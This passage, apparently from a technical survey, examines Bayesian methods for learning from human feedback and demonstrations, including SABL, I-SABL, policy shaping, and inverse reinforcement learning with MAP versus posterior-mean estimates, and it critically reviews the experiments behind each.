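A reward-focused trainer might have an error rate of 0.2 and stay silent with probability 0.1 after judging an action right and 0.9 after judging it wrong. If the action was right, the probability of silence is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. If it was wrong, the probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. Silence therefore divides the odds that the action was right by about 2.8, while a punishment divides them by 4.

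Suppose the learner has four actions with equal weights and tries one, and the trainer says nothing. The weight of that action falls from 0.25 to 0.26/(0.26 + 3 × 0.74), or about 0.10, and each of the others rises to about 0.30, so the learner will try a different action next time.

Now suppose that, from experience with other trainers, the learner starts with a prior of 0.7 on one action and 0.1 on each of the others. After one silence, the favoured action has a posterior of 0.45 and each of the others has 0.18, so it is still the MAP estimate. After a second silence, its posterior falls to 0.22, slightly below the 0.26 for each of the others.

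The prior therefore gives the favoured action one more trial. Even if that action is right, the trainer responds to it with silence or punishment 28% of the time, and a learner with equal weights would then drop it. The learner with the prior drops it within the first two trials only if both get a bad reaction, which happens about 8% of the time. If the favoured action is wrong, the prior usually wastes one trial.

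### When the trainer's habits are unknown

A learner that meets a new trainer won't usually know the two silence probabilities. Loftin and colleagues designed a second algorithm, Inferring SABL or I-SABL, which averages over them:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 P(h \mid \pi, \mu_+, \mu_-)\, d\mu_+\, d\mu_-$$

They call this a maximum likelihood estimate too, which is correct for the policy, since the estimate favors no policy in advance. But the average over possible strategies gives every pair of silence probabilities the same density, which is a prior over strategies. This prior is easy to miss because a density of 1 does not show up in the formula.

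Loftin and colleagues justify the uniform density by saying they don't know whether any strategy is more likely than another, and they expect the choice to matter little once there is enough data. The choice matters more at the start. Because the prior treats reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers symmetrically, silence is equally probable after right and wrong actions until the trainer gives an explicit reaction. Before then, a policy under which every action so far was right and one under which every action was wrong would fit even a long run of silence equally well.

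A single praise makes low values of $\mu_+$ more probable, so the average of $\mu_+$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while the average of $\mu_-$ stays at 1/2. If the trainer then says nothing after an action in a different situation, the silence is slight evidence against that action. With an error rate of 0.2 and four actions, the action's weight falls from 0.25 to about 0.21.

For tasks with several steps, Loftin and colleagues replaced the uniform prior over a continuous range of strategies with a uniform prior over three: balanced (0.1, 0.1), reward-focused (0.1, 0.9) and punishment-focused (0.9, 0.1), with $\mu_+$ given first. Under this prior, the same praise and silence reduce the weight to about 0.15.

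Some evidence suggests that a learner can recover from a poor prior over strategies. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated people who taught a robot which screws count as short by pointing at one short screw at a time. Some tended to point at the longest of the short screws, which nearly reveals the cut-off, and others pointed at random. In one test, 90% of people used the more informative strategy, but the robot's prior treated the two as equally common. A robot that kept this prior fixed made more sorting errors than one that assumed everyone used the informative strategy. A robot that updated its belief about the person's strategy along with its belief about the cut-off eventually performed as well as one that was given the strategy from the start.

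I-SABL has a further difficulty, which is that sharing one strategy across all situations ties their estimates together. The learner can no longer treat each situation separately, and scoring millions of policies one by one would be slow. Loftin and colleagues use expectation maximisation, a standard method for problems with hidden quantities. It starts from a random policy and works out how well each pair of silence probabilities would explain the history if that policy were the intended one. Then, for each situation, it picks the action with the highest value of

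$$\alpha\,(\text{praises} - \text{punishments}) + \beta\,(\text{silences})$$

where the counts are the reactions to that action in that situation. The number $\alpha$ is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than not. The number $\beta$ is negative if the history points to a reward-focused trainer and positive if it points to a punishment-focused one. The procedure repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. Like Syed and Schapire's algorithm, it can stop at a local peak.

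### What a wrong guess about the trainer costs

Loftin and colleagues measured how much a wrong assumption slows learning, using simulated trainers in a 15-by-15 grid world. The intended policy was the best route to one of 48 goals while avoiding neither, either or both of two kinds of obstacle, which gives 192 candidates. The learner started with equal probabilities for these candidates and zero for every other policy, which is a strong prior. The table shows the average number of steps before the intended policy became the most probable.

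| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | failed | 51 |

"Failed" means the learner did not find the policy in most runs. Assuming that the trainer is balanced is slow but safe, since the learner ignores silence. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's real strategy is much worse. With the numbers from the four-action example, a reward-focused trainer stays silent after a wrong action 74% of the time. A learner that expects a punishment-focused trainer treats each silence as approval and multiplies the odds of the wrong action by 2.8. On average, it grows more confident in whatever action it tried first, so it keeps repeating that action.

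I-SABL came close to the version of SABL that was given the right strategy, and their confidence intervals overlap. However, the simulated trainers followed exactly the model that both algorithms assume, and they used one of the three strategies on I-SABL's list.

### Teaching a cartoon dog

The tests with people were two online studies in which volunteers trained an animated dog to chase rats out of a corn field. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of twelve points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Volunteers could reward or punish the dog with the keyboard, and they decided when to stop. Some were university students and others came from dog-training forums.

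Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions by how often the trainer reacted to right and wrong actions. They classed 125 as reward-focused, 93 as balanced, 6 as punishment-focused and 3 as inactive, meaning the trainer seldom reacted. The conference paper labels these as participants, but only 169 people took part, and many trained more than one dog. In most sessions, then, the trainer's silence was informative.

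The recruitment explains part of this, because rewarding good behaviour and ignoring the rest is a common method of dog training. In three later studies with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, about 86% of the 519 classified sessions were balanced and only 11% were reward-focused. The learner's appearance (dog, robot, snake or arrow) made no significant difference.

These frequencies could replace the uniform prior over strategies. With the volunteers' frequencies for the three main strategies and an error rate of 0.2, a first silence, before any praise or punishment, would lower the weight of the tried action from 0.25 to about 0.13. With the Mechanical Turk frequencies, the weight would fall only to 0.19. A prior taken from dog trainers would make a learner treat other people's silence as stronger evidence against an action than it is.

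The first volunteer study compared SABL with two learners that average numerical rewards, one that ignored silence and one that counted it as zero. The dog learned the right response to all twelve positions in 53% of the SABL sessions, against 17% for the learner that ignored silence and 19% for the one that counted it. SABL also needed fewer steps to learn all twelve.

Both of SABL's silence probabilities were set to 0.1 in these studies, so it ignored silence too, and its advantage must have come from how it handled explicit reactions. It weighed them as evidence instead of averaging them, and it used only the last reaction to each action, so that trainers could correct an accidental one. The numerical learners added up all the reactions to an action. The results don't show how much each of these two differences contributed.

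The second study tested the inference from silence more directly, by comparing I-SABL with SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about as long to get half or three-quarters of the positions right. I-SABL did better later, once it had received enough praise to infer what the trainer's silence meant. SABL's success rate was less than half its rate in the first study, which Loftin and colleagues attribute to the larger share of experienced dog trainers, whose silences SABL ignored. The study did not include the numerical learners, so there is no direct comparison between them and I-SABL.

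According to the 2014 technical report by Loftin and colleagues, 126 people took part in the first study, but only 71 finished training at least one dog and 51 finished two or more. In the second study, 43 took part, 26 finished at least one dog and 18 finished two or more. The analysis included only sessions that the volunteer had declared complete. The published figures don't show whether people tended to abandon the dogs that learned worst. If they did, the success rates are too high for every algorithm, and probably most inflated for the weakest ones.

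All the learners started without a preference among policies, although an informative prior would have been easy to devise. For example, the correct response is the same at all three positions on each edge, so a prior that linked them would have let one praise count for all three. The studies therefore support one model of feedback over another, but they don't test whether a MAP estimate with a good prior would beat the MLE.

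### Combining feedback with the learner's own experience

A year before SABL, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), had also treated feedback as evidence about the policy. Their learner receives an ordinary reward from its environment, such as points in a game, and a person sometimes labels its actions "right" or "wrong". Each label is correct with probability $C$. Let $\Delta_a$ be the number of "right" labels for action $a$ minus the number of "wrong" ones. If each situation has one best action, the probability that it is $a$, judging by the labels alone, is

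$$\pi_F(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{b \ne a} \Delta_b}$$

For $C = 1-\varepsilon$, these are the same weights SABL gives for praise and punishment from a balanced trainer. Griffith and colleagues do not use silence.

Their method, called Advise, uses the weights differently from SABL. The learner estimates the probability that each action is best, $\pi_R(a \mid s)$, from the rewards it has received. It multiplies this by $\pi_F(a \mid s)$, rescales, and uses the result as its probability of taking each action. The learner's own experience thus serves as an informative prior. Suppose that experience gives one action a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, and that $C$ is 0.8. After one "wrong" label, the favoured action still leads with 0.37, against 0.21 for each of the others. After two, it falls to 0.13. This prior also improves as the learner gains experience,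 whereas a prior taken from earlier users stays fixed.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using a program in place of a human teacher. They compared it with three methods that turn labels into rewards, on a scale where a learner without feedback scores zero. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of the other methods scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise still scored highest in Frogger, with 0.22 against 0.09 for the next best method. In Pac-Man it scored 0.13, below the 0.25 scored by a method that adds a bonus to the value of approved actions.

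Advise needs an estimate of $C$ in advance. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the labels nearly useless, while an estimate of 1 sped up learning. Griffith and colleagues recommend a slight overestimate, though they warn that overestimating can produce a bad policy when feedback is rare. Ghosal and colleagues instead recommend erring on the low side for $\beta$. The recommendations probably differ because Advise also receives the game's reward, which can correct mistakes caused by trusting the teacher too much.

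Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, removed the need to know $C$ by having the learner estimate it for each trainer. The learner does this by comparing the trainer's labels with what it has learned from reward. In a simulation with eight trainers, whose labels were correct between 20% and 90% of the time, the estimates all converged to the true values. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner could reverse the labels. With $C$ fixed at 0.8, the unreliable trainers seriously harmed learning.

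Suppose there are two actions and no other information. A trainer who wants "archive" and is right 80% of the time produces the same labels, with the same probabilities, as a trainer who wants "delete" and is right 20% of the time. Only a prior can distinguish the two, however much feedback there is. SABL and I-SABL avoid the problem by assuming an error rate below one half. This seems reasonable for the volunteers, who made mistakes in about 8.5% of their explicit reactions.

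### Near misses, changing habits and late reactions

Both SABL and policy shaping assume that each situation has one right action and that all the others are equally wrong. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, object that people also praise actions that are nearly right, especially when they are not sure themselves what would be best. In their model the actions lie on a scale, and the probability of praise falls with the distance between the action and the trainer's favourite:

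$$P(\text{praise} \mid a) = \mu_+ \exp\!\left(-\frac{(a-a^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $a^*$ is the favourite, and $\mu_+$ is now the highest probability of praise instead of a probability of silence. The probability of punishment rises with distance, and silence has the remaining probability. With $\mu_+ = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 1$, the probability of praise is 0.9 for the favourite, 0.55 one step away and 0.12 two steps away. Praise for an action is then strong evidence against distant actions being the favourite, but only weak evidence against neighbouring ones. In SABL with an error rate of 0.1, praise is nine-to-one evidence against every other action, whatever its distance.

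The learning algorithm averages over the highest probabilities of praise and punishment with a uniform prior, as I-SABL does with the silence probabilities, and fits $\sigma$ separately. He et al. tested it with 40 students, who trained a lamp with ten brightness levels for reading, watching videos and talking. The new algorithm took about 6.0 steps per activity to find the student's preferred level, while I-SABL took 8.2. Students who set the level themselves took 7.9, because they had to compare similar levels and tended to overshoot. In another experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats, and the new algorithm again beat I-SABL.

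The actions in both tasks had a natural order, so a near miss was well defined. For "archive", "leave" and "delete", someone would first have to decide how far apart the actions are. But the algorithm also beat I-SABL with simulated trainers whose reactions followed no such curve, as long as the best action was the most likely to be praised and the least likely to be punished.

Some trainers also change strategy during a session. In the first volunteer study, Loftin and colleagues found that about 85% of sessions kept to one strategy from the first half to the second, and that 7% went from reward-focused to balanced. One volunteer described rewarding every correct response at first, then only some of them at random as the dog improved. This person's silence initially meant that the dog was wrong, but later it could also follow a correct response. I-SABL assumes one strategy throughout, so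 it would keep treating those later silences as evidence against correct actions. Losey and O'Malley suggest handling changes in strategy by giving less weight to older evidence about it, but they did not test this.

A trainer may also use a strategy that is not on the learner's list. I-SABL's continuous range covers every pair of fixed silence probabilities, but not a trainer who ignores mistakes in hard situations and punishes them in easy ones. Losey and O'Malley tested this problem in a simulation where people demonstrated routes through a grid and took some actions completely at random. Inferring the strategy still worked better than assuming a fixed one. However, random actions are a fairly mild departure from the listed strategies, because they don't push the estimate in any particular direction.

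Finally, a reaction may concern an action other than the one the learner has just taken. Thomaz and Breazeal found in 2006 that people sometimes give rewards in anticipation, to encourage what they hope the learner will do next. Others react too late, and one volunteer in the dog studies complained of bad timing with both rewards and punishments. Loftin and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not allow for delay, and suggest spreading each reaction over several recent actions. Without such a correction, a reward meant for the dog's response to the previous rat counts in favour of its response to the next one. With an error rate of 0.2, that reward multiplies the odds that the new response is the intended one by four.

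## Estimating the goal or reward behind the actions

Someone who walks around a table to reach the coffee machine would walk straight to it if the table were gone. A learner that has only counted the person's moves can't predict this, because it has no data on the room without the table. If the learner instead works out where the person was going, it can plan a route through the changed room and use that as its estimate of the intended policy. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

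In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* made the idea Bayesian by treating an expert's actions as evidence about the reward. They argue that the reward is generally the shortest and most transferable description of a task, and that it determines the best policy in every situation, including unvisited ones. The learner has to infer the reward, which requires a model of how actions change the world and an assumption about how people plan. Syed and Schapire's value-based prior also links situations through a reward, but the designer supplies that reward.

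### How well a reward explains the actions

For a noisily rational person with reward function $R$, the probability of the observed actions is

$$P(h \mid R) = \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i;R))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,b;R))}$$

$Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acting as well as possible. To compute it, the learner must solve a planning problem for each candidate reward. The MLE and the MAP estimate are now rewards instead of policies, and the learner estimates the intended policy as the best policy for the estimated reward. Slips still affect the likelihood, but the learner doesn't copy them into the policy, which is an advantage over counting actions.

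Suppose a colleague leaves their desk for either the coffee machine or the printer. Each step has a reward of $-1$, and $\beta$ is 1. Going left, the coffee machine is 3 steps away and the printer is 5. Going right, the coffee machine is 5 steps away and the printer is 4. The colleague turns left with probability 0.88 if the goal is coffee and 0.27 if it is the printer, so after a left turn the MLE is coffee. If the colleague prints four times as often as they drink coffee, coffee has a prior of 0.2. One left turn raises its probability only to 0.45, so the MAP estimate is still the printer. If the colleague comes back and turns left again on the same errand, the probability of coffee rises to 0.73 and both estimates are coffee. The learner can then use the estimated goal to predict the colleague's route from any other desk.

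### Maximum entropy as maximum likelihood

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different principle. They looked for a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions, which we can think of as paths. Suppose each path $\tau$ has a list of features $f(\tau)$, such as its length and the number of hills, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, $w \cdot f(\tau)$. Many distributions over paths would match the demonstrator's average features. The principle of maximum entropy selects the least committed of these. If every action has a certain outcome, the result is

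$$P(\tau \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z(w)}$$

where $Z(w)$ is the sum of the numerator over all paths. The log-likelihood of $n$ observed paths is then $w \cdot \sum_i f(\tau_i) - n \log Z(w)$. Its slope with respect to the weights is the observed total of each feature minus $n$ times the average that the distribution predicts. The slope is zero exactly when the two match, which is the condition the method began with. The log-likelihood is concave in $w$, so any weights that satisfy the condition are also the maximum likelihood estimate.

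This formula is not exact when actions have uncertain outcomes, because it lets a path's probability depend on chance outcomes the person could not have foreseen. A later version, maximum causal entropy, lets each action depend only on what has happened so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. Here the person's policy is again noisily rational, with $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(Q(s,a))$, but the value of a situation is $\log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a))$ instead of the value of its best action.

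The difference matters when some choices leave more options open. Suppose one door leads to three equally good routes out of a building and another door leads to a single route that is just as good. Maximum entropy gives each of the four routes a probability of one quarter, so it predicts that the person uses the first door 75% of the time. Under Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, the two doors have the same value, so the person uses each half of the time. If someone does use the first door 75% of the time, a learner with the maximum entropy model can account for this with equal rewards. A learner using Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood with $\beta = 1$ would conclude that the first door leads to about 1.1 more reward.

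So maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is maximum likelihood estimation for one kind of noisily rational person. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the conditions for the causal version. The reward must be a weighted sum of features, the person must follow the policy just described, and the demonstrations must be long enough. If the reward is a neural network, a learner can still maximise the likelihood, but the equivalence with matching average features no longer holds in this form.

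### Priors over rewards and the case for the mean

Ramachandran and Amir's reason for keeping a whole distribution is that a typical history contains too little information to single out one reward. They suggest several priors, depending on what the learner knows about the task:

- A uniform prior within fixed limits, for a learner with no other information.
- A Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero, for tasks where most situations have negligible rewards.
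- A Beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range, for planning tasks where a few goals have high rewards and everything else has low ones.

All of these priors treat the reward of each situation as independent of the others. For adventure games in which a player looks for treasure and avoids guards, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior based on the Ising model from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of similar situations. For example, once the player has the treasure, it makes no difference whether the door is locked, so the situations with the door locked and unlocked should have similar rewards. The estimated rewards were closer to the true ones with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian prior.

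They write the likelihood with an unspecified normalising constant, and their proof that the computation converges quickly treats this constant as the same for every reward. But the denominator in the formula above depends on $R$. Without this denominator, adding 1 to the reward of every situation would raise the likelihood, even though it wouldn't change the person's best actions.

To summarise the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir use its mean. One reason is that the mean minimises the expected squared error of the estimated reward. The other reason concerns the policy. Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the number of times that policy $\pi$ visits situation $s$ on average, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is $\sum_s d_\pi(s) R(s)$, which is linear in the reward, so averaging it over the posterior gives

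$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi)] = \sum_s d_\pi(s)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s)]$$

This is the value of the policy under the mean reward. The best policy for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value, given everything the learner believes. Ramachandran and Amir state a stronger theorem, that the same policy minimises the expected loss however one combines the losses from different starting situations. The linear argument supports this for the sum of the losses but not, for instance, for the largest loss.

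They compute the mean with a sampling algorithm that moves through the space of rewards in small steps, accepts or rejects each step according to the ratio of posterior densities, and averages the rewards it visits. The algorithm also keeps the best policy for the current reward, because a small step usually changes that policy only slightly or not at all. On random tasks with 10 to 1,000 situations, the mean under a uniform prior came closer to the true reward than a 2000 algorithm by Ng and Russell, and led to better policies. The simulated experts were imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

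Ramachandran and Amir proved that if the expert's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior. But they preferred the posterior mean to the MAP estimate because the posterior usually has several peaks, and the highest one may not be representative of the rest.

### Choi and Kim's case for the MAP estimate

In 2011, Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for the opposite choice. Their argument has four steps:

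1. Infinitely many rewards make the demonstrated policy optimal, so a learner needs some way to choose among them.
2. The posterior also gives weight to rewards under which the demonstrated actions are mistakes, because a noisily rational person can make mistakes.
3. The mean averages over all of these rewards, so the best policy for the mean can contradict the demonstrations.
4. The MAP estimate is a single point that maximises the posterior, so the mass of inconsistent rewards elsewhere can't pull it away.

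Steps 1 and 2 are clearly correct. For step 3, Choi and Kim give an example with five situations in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the left end. The reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end, and zero in between. The best policy is to try to move right everywhere. The learner sees this action in every situation and has to estimate the two end rewards, knowing that they lie between 0 and 1. With Gaussian priors centred on the true values, the posterior mean makes it better to stay at the left end once there, while the MAP estimate leads to the best policy. With a uniform prior, the mean gives the wrong action in two situations, and the MAP estimate again leads to the best policy.

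In this example, if a move off either end leaves the person in place, moving right everywhere is optimal only when the left reward is less than about 0.26 times the right one. Under the uniform prior, this holds for only 13% of the possible pairs of rewards, so the five observed actions have to outweigh a prior that mostly favours staying on the left.

A further problem with the Gaussian version is its prior. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean equals the true reward, but the Gaussians have a standard deviation of 1, and restricting them to the range from 0 to 1 cuts off most of each. The truncated distributions have means of about 0.47 and 0.54, while their peaks stay at 0.1 and 1. So before the learner sees any actions, the MAP estimate is exactly right and the mean is far off. The example does show that a mean can contradict the demonstrations, but much of the contrast between the two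 estimates comes from the prior.

The contradiction in step 3 also requires the learner to be unsure whether the demonstrated actions were right. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so an average of such rewards satisfies them too. If almost all of the posterior is on rewards that agree with the demonstrations, the mean will normally agree with them as well. When much of the posterior is on other rewards, the learner believes there is a real chance that the person slipped, and departing from the demonstrations may be the better choice. Ramachandran and Amir showed that it is, if the prior and the model of slips are correct. Choi and Kim's demonstrator never slips, so any departure in their example is a mistake.

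This also limits step 4. The MAP estimate is unaffected by rewards far from the peak, but ignoring them is an advantage only if they are misleading. They may instead be real possibilities that the learner should consider.

### Earlier algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim add that most earlier algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning were already computing MAP estimates. These algorithms maximise a measure $f(h;R)$ of how well a reward $R$ fits the data $h$, sometimes with a penalty on the reward. Choi and Kim take $\exp(\beta f(h;R))$ as the likelihood and turn the penalty into a prior.

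| Algorithm | What the likelihood rewards | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell, from sampled paths | The expert's value being close to the best possible | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | The same, sometimes squared | Gaussian |
| Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method | Doing well against the expert on the worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | Action probabilities close to the expert's | Uniform |
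| Maximum entropy | High probability of the observed paths | Uniform |

Four of the five algorithms have a uniform prior, so under these likelihoods their estimates are also maximum likelihood estimates. For maximum entropy, the likelihood is a real probability of the data, but for the others it is the exponential of a score, which need not add up to the same total over possible histories for every reward. The estimates from these other algorithms are closer to the "penalized likelihood" that Syed and Schapire acknowledged in their work on policies. The correspondence shows what each algorithm implicitly assumes and where a designer could add a better prior. It doesn't show whether the posterior's peak is more accurate than its mean, since almost any algorithm that maximises a score could be described the same way.

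The practical case for the MAP estimate is stronger. Each policy's value is a linear function of the reward, and the optimal value is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex in the reward and differentiable almost everywhere. Choi and Kim use this to maximise the posterior by gradient ascent. They can reuse earlier computations while the same policy stays optimal, which made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. The search can end at a local maximum, but it took far less time than sampling. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, also chose MAP estimation, which let them turn small problems into a standard type of convex optimisation.

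### What the experiments found

In Choi and Kim's main test, a simulated expert moved around a grid divided into regions, each with its own reward weight. The true weights came from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The learner received 10 paths of 50 steps each. Two of the methods used the same prior and likelihood, and differed only in whether they returned the mean or the MAP estimate. Each cell in the table gives the number for the mean first and the MAP estimate second, and lower numbers are better.

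| | 24×24 grid, 36 weights | 24×24 grid, 144 weights | 32×32 grid, 64 weights | 32×32 grid, 256 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost, uniform prior | 1.38 / 0.13 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.35 / 1.63 | 2.24 / 1.34 |
| Value lost, Gaussian prior | 2.21 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.77 |
| Error in weights, uniform prior | 3.27 / 4.45 | 5.67 / 8.46 | 3.78 / 5.68 | 7.89 / 10.50 |
| Error in weights, Gaussian prior | 0.86 / 0.83 | 1.36 / 1.30 | 0.98 / 0.94 | 1.71 / 1.62 |

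Choi and Kim write that the MAP estimate was "consistently better" on both measures, which is true with the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, however, the mean had the smaller error in the weights in all four cases and lost less value in one. The MAP estimate probably did badly on the weights because larger rewards make an expert's consistently good actions more probable, so without an informative prior the estimate drifts towards the limits of the range. The resulting policy can still be good, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which actions are best.

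The result with the Gaussian prior is harder to explain. If the true weights come from the prior and the expert behaves as the likelihood assumes, no estimate has a lower expected squared error than the exact posterior mean. Yet the MAP estimate was slightly more accurate in every case. The sampling may have been imprecise. The expert also never made mistakes, while the likelihood gives mistakes some probability, and this mismatch may have hurt the mean more than the MAP estimate. There were also only ten sets of training data. The choice of prior affected the weights much more than the choice between the mean and the MAP estimate.

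A second test used a car race with 3,150 situations. The expert valued reaching the goal at 1 and each step at high speed at 0.1. Both estimates of the value of high speed were about three times too high, at 0.32 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The two estimates differed only slightly, but the resulting behaviour differed a lot. The expert reached the goal in about 20 steps, the policy from the MAP estimate in 25 and the policy from the mean in 33. A high enough reward for speed gives the driver a reason to stay on the track instead of finishing. For a second expert who preferred low speeds, both estimates led to the right policy.

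For experts who make no mistakes, these tests favour the MAP estimate, as Choi and Kim computed it, over a mean estimated by sampling. They are weaker evidence about people who often make mistakes. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Choi and Kim later extended the framework to model an expert's mistakes explicitly. When Jha and colleagues inferred programs instead of rewards, the MAP estimate did as well as a larger set of candidates.

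### A prior about what the demonstrator believes

The priors so far describe what the person wants. But a person who walks towards a locked door may want what is behind it, or may only believe that the door is open. Wei and colleagues estimate the person's reward and the person's beliefs about the environment together. Let $\hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the person assigns to situation $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$. The likelihood of the actions depends on both $R$ and $\hat{P}$, since people plan with the beliefs they have. The prior then favours beliefs that match what actually happened, and the MAP estimate maximises the average over the history of

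$$\log \pi(a \mid s; R, \hat{P}) + \lambda \log \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$$

The number $\lambda$ represents how accurate the learner takes the person's beliefs to be. Without the second term, the learner could explain any action by a high reward or by a falsely optimistic belief about where the action leads. The second term uses the transitions recorded in the history, so it is not quite a prior in the usual sense. With $\lambda = 1$, the expression is the ordinary joint log-likelihood of the actions and transitions for a person whose beliefs are exactly right.

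Wei and colleagues show that a large $\lambda$ also makes the learner cautious. The learner raises the reward of the expert's real paths and lowers the value of the paths it simulates, which it can do by adjusting $\hat{P}$ as well as the reward. Because the recorded transitions fix $\hat{P}$ where there are data, the learner adjusts it mostly in situations the data don't cover, and in effect plans for the worst case there.

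One experiment varied $\lambda$, the strength of the prior, in a 5-by-5 grid where the expert walked to one corner, using 100 demonstrations. The reward was estimated as probabilities over the cells, and the corner's true value was 1. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the corner got 0.21 and some of the rest went to cells far from it. The corner got 0.43 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.41 with $\lambda = 10$, with almost all of the rest on nearby cells. A method that first fitted the environment and then the reward gave the corner 0.36. With the weakest prior, the learner's estimate of the environment also included many diagonal moves that the grid does not allow, and these tended to point at the goal. Most of the benefit appeared by $\lambda = 0.5$, so the prior didn't need precise tuning here.

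Wei and colleagues tested two versions of the method on simulated walking and running robots, using ten expert demonstrations and a larger set of other recorded movements. They report that their algorithms beat the earlier ones in six of nine settings and came close to the best in two more. Their algorithms did clearly worse in the ninth, where the recordings covered little of the expert's behaviour and planning for the worst may have been too conservative. The figures for the earlier algorithms came from a previous paper. These results are for MAP estimates, though Wei and colleagues say that approximating the full posterior would be feasible.

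### How people infer goals

People infer one another's goals all the time, so their judgements are a natural comparison for these models. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, asked which prior over goals best matches the way people do it. Participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. The models assumed that the alien was noisily rational and that each step cost it an amount proportional to the distance. They differed only in the prior:

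- The single-goal model assumes that the alien has one fixed destination.
- The changing-goal model lets the alien switch destinations after any step, with a fixed probability.
- The subgoal model lets the alien pass through an intermediate point on the way to its destination.

A simple heuristic, used for comparison, assumes that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. It is the extreme case of the changing-goal model, because it lets the goal change at every step and ignores earlier movements.

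In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 partial paths taken by an alien in mazes with three marked goals. They picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. In the second, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged which goal the alien was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, cross-validated so that overfitting doesn't inflate the results.

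| | Single goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Future route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths led straight to one goal. The informative paths were those on which the alien went around a wall with a gap in it. Its latest steps fitted goals A and B equally well, but an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the heuristic gave them about equal probability. If the alien then turned towards B, people's ratings switched at once, as did the changing-goal model's estimates, but the single-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

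Only the subgoal model predicted people's judgements well in the third experiment. When an alien made the same detour from several starting points, people expected it to do so again. A subgoal can explain any detour, so a learner that used only the likelihood would infer a subgoal from every detour. With the prior, the learner needs more evidence before it infers one.

No single prior fit people's judgments best in all three experiments, and the best settings for one prior changed with the task. The best-fitting probability of switching goals was 0.25 when people judged the current goal and 0.65 when they judged an earlier one. Baker and colleagues suggest that asking about earlier goals may itself have led people to expect goals to change. A designer who wanted to give a machine the human prior over goals would have to choose among these priors and settings.

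The experiments measure how well the models agree with human observers. They can't measure accuracy, because the experimenters drew the paths and the aliens had no actual goals. They also give only weak evidence about whether to use a single estimate or a full posterior. The models matched people's graded ratings with full posterior probabilities, which a single best guess could not have done. But Baker and colleagues averaged the ratings across participants, so part of the gradation may come from people who were each fairly sure of a different goal.

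## Learning from comparisons in language models

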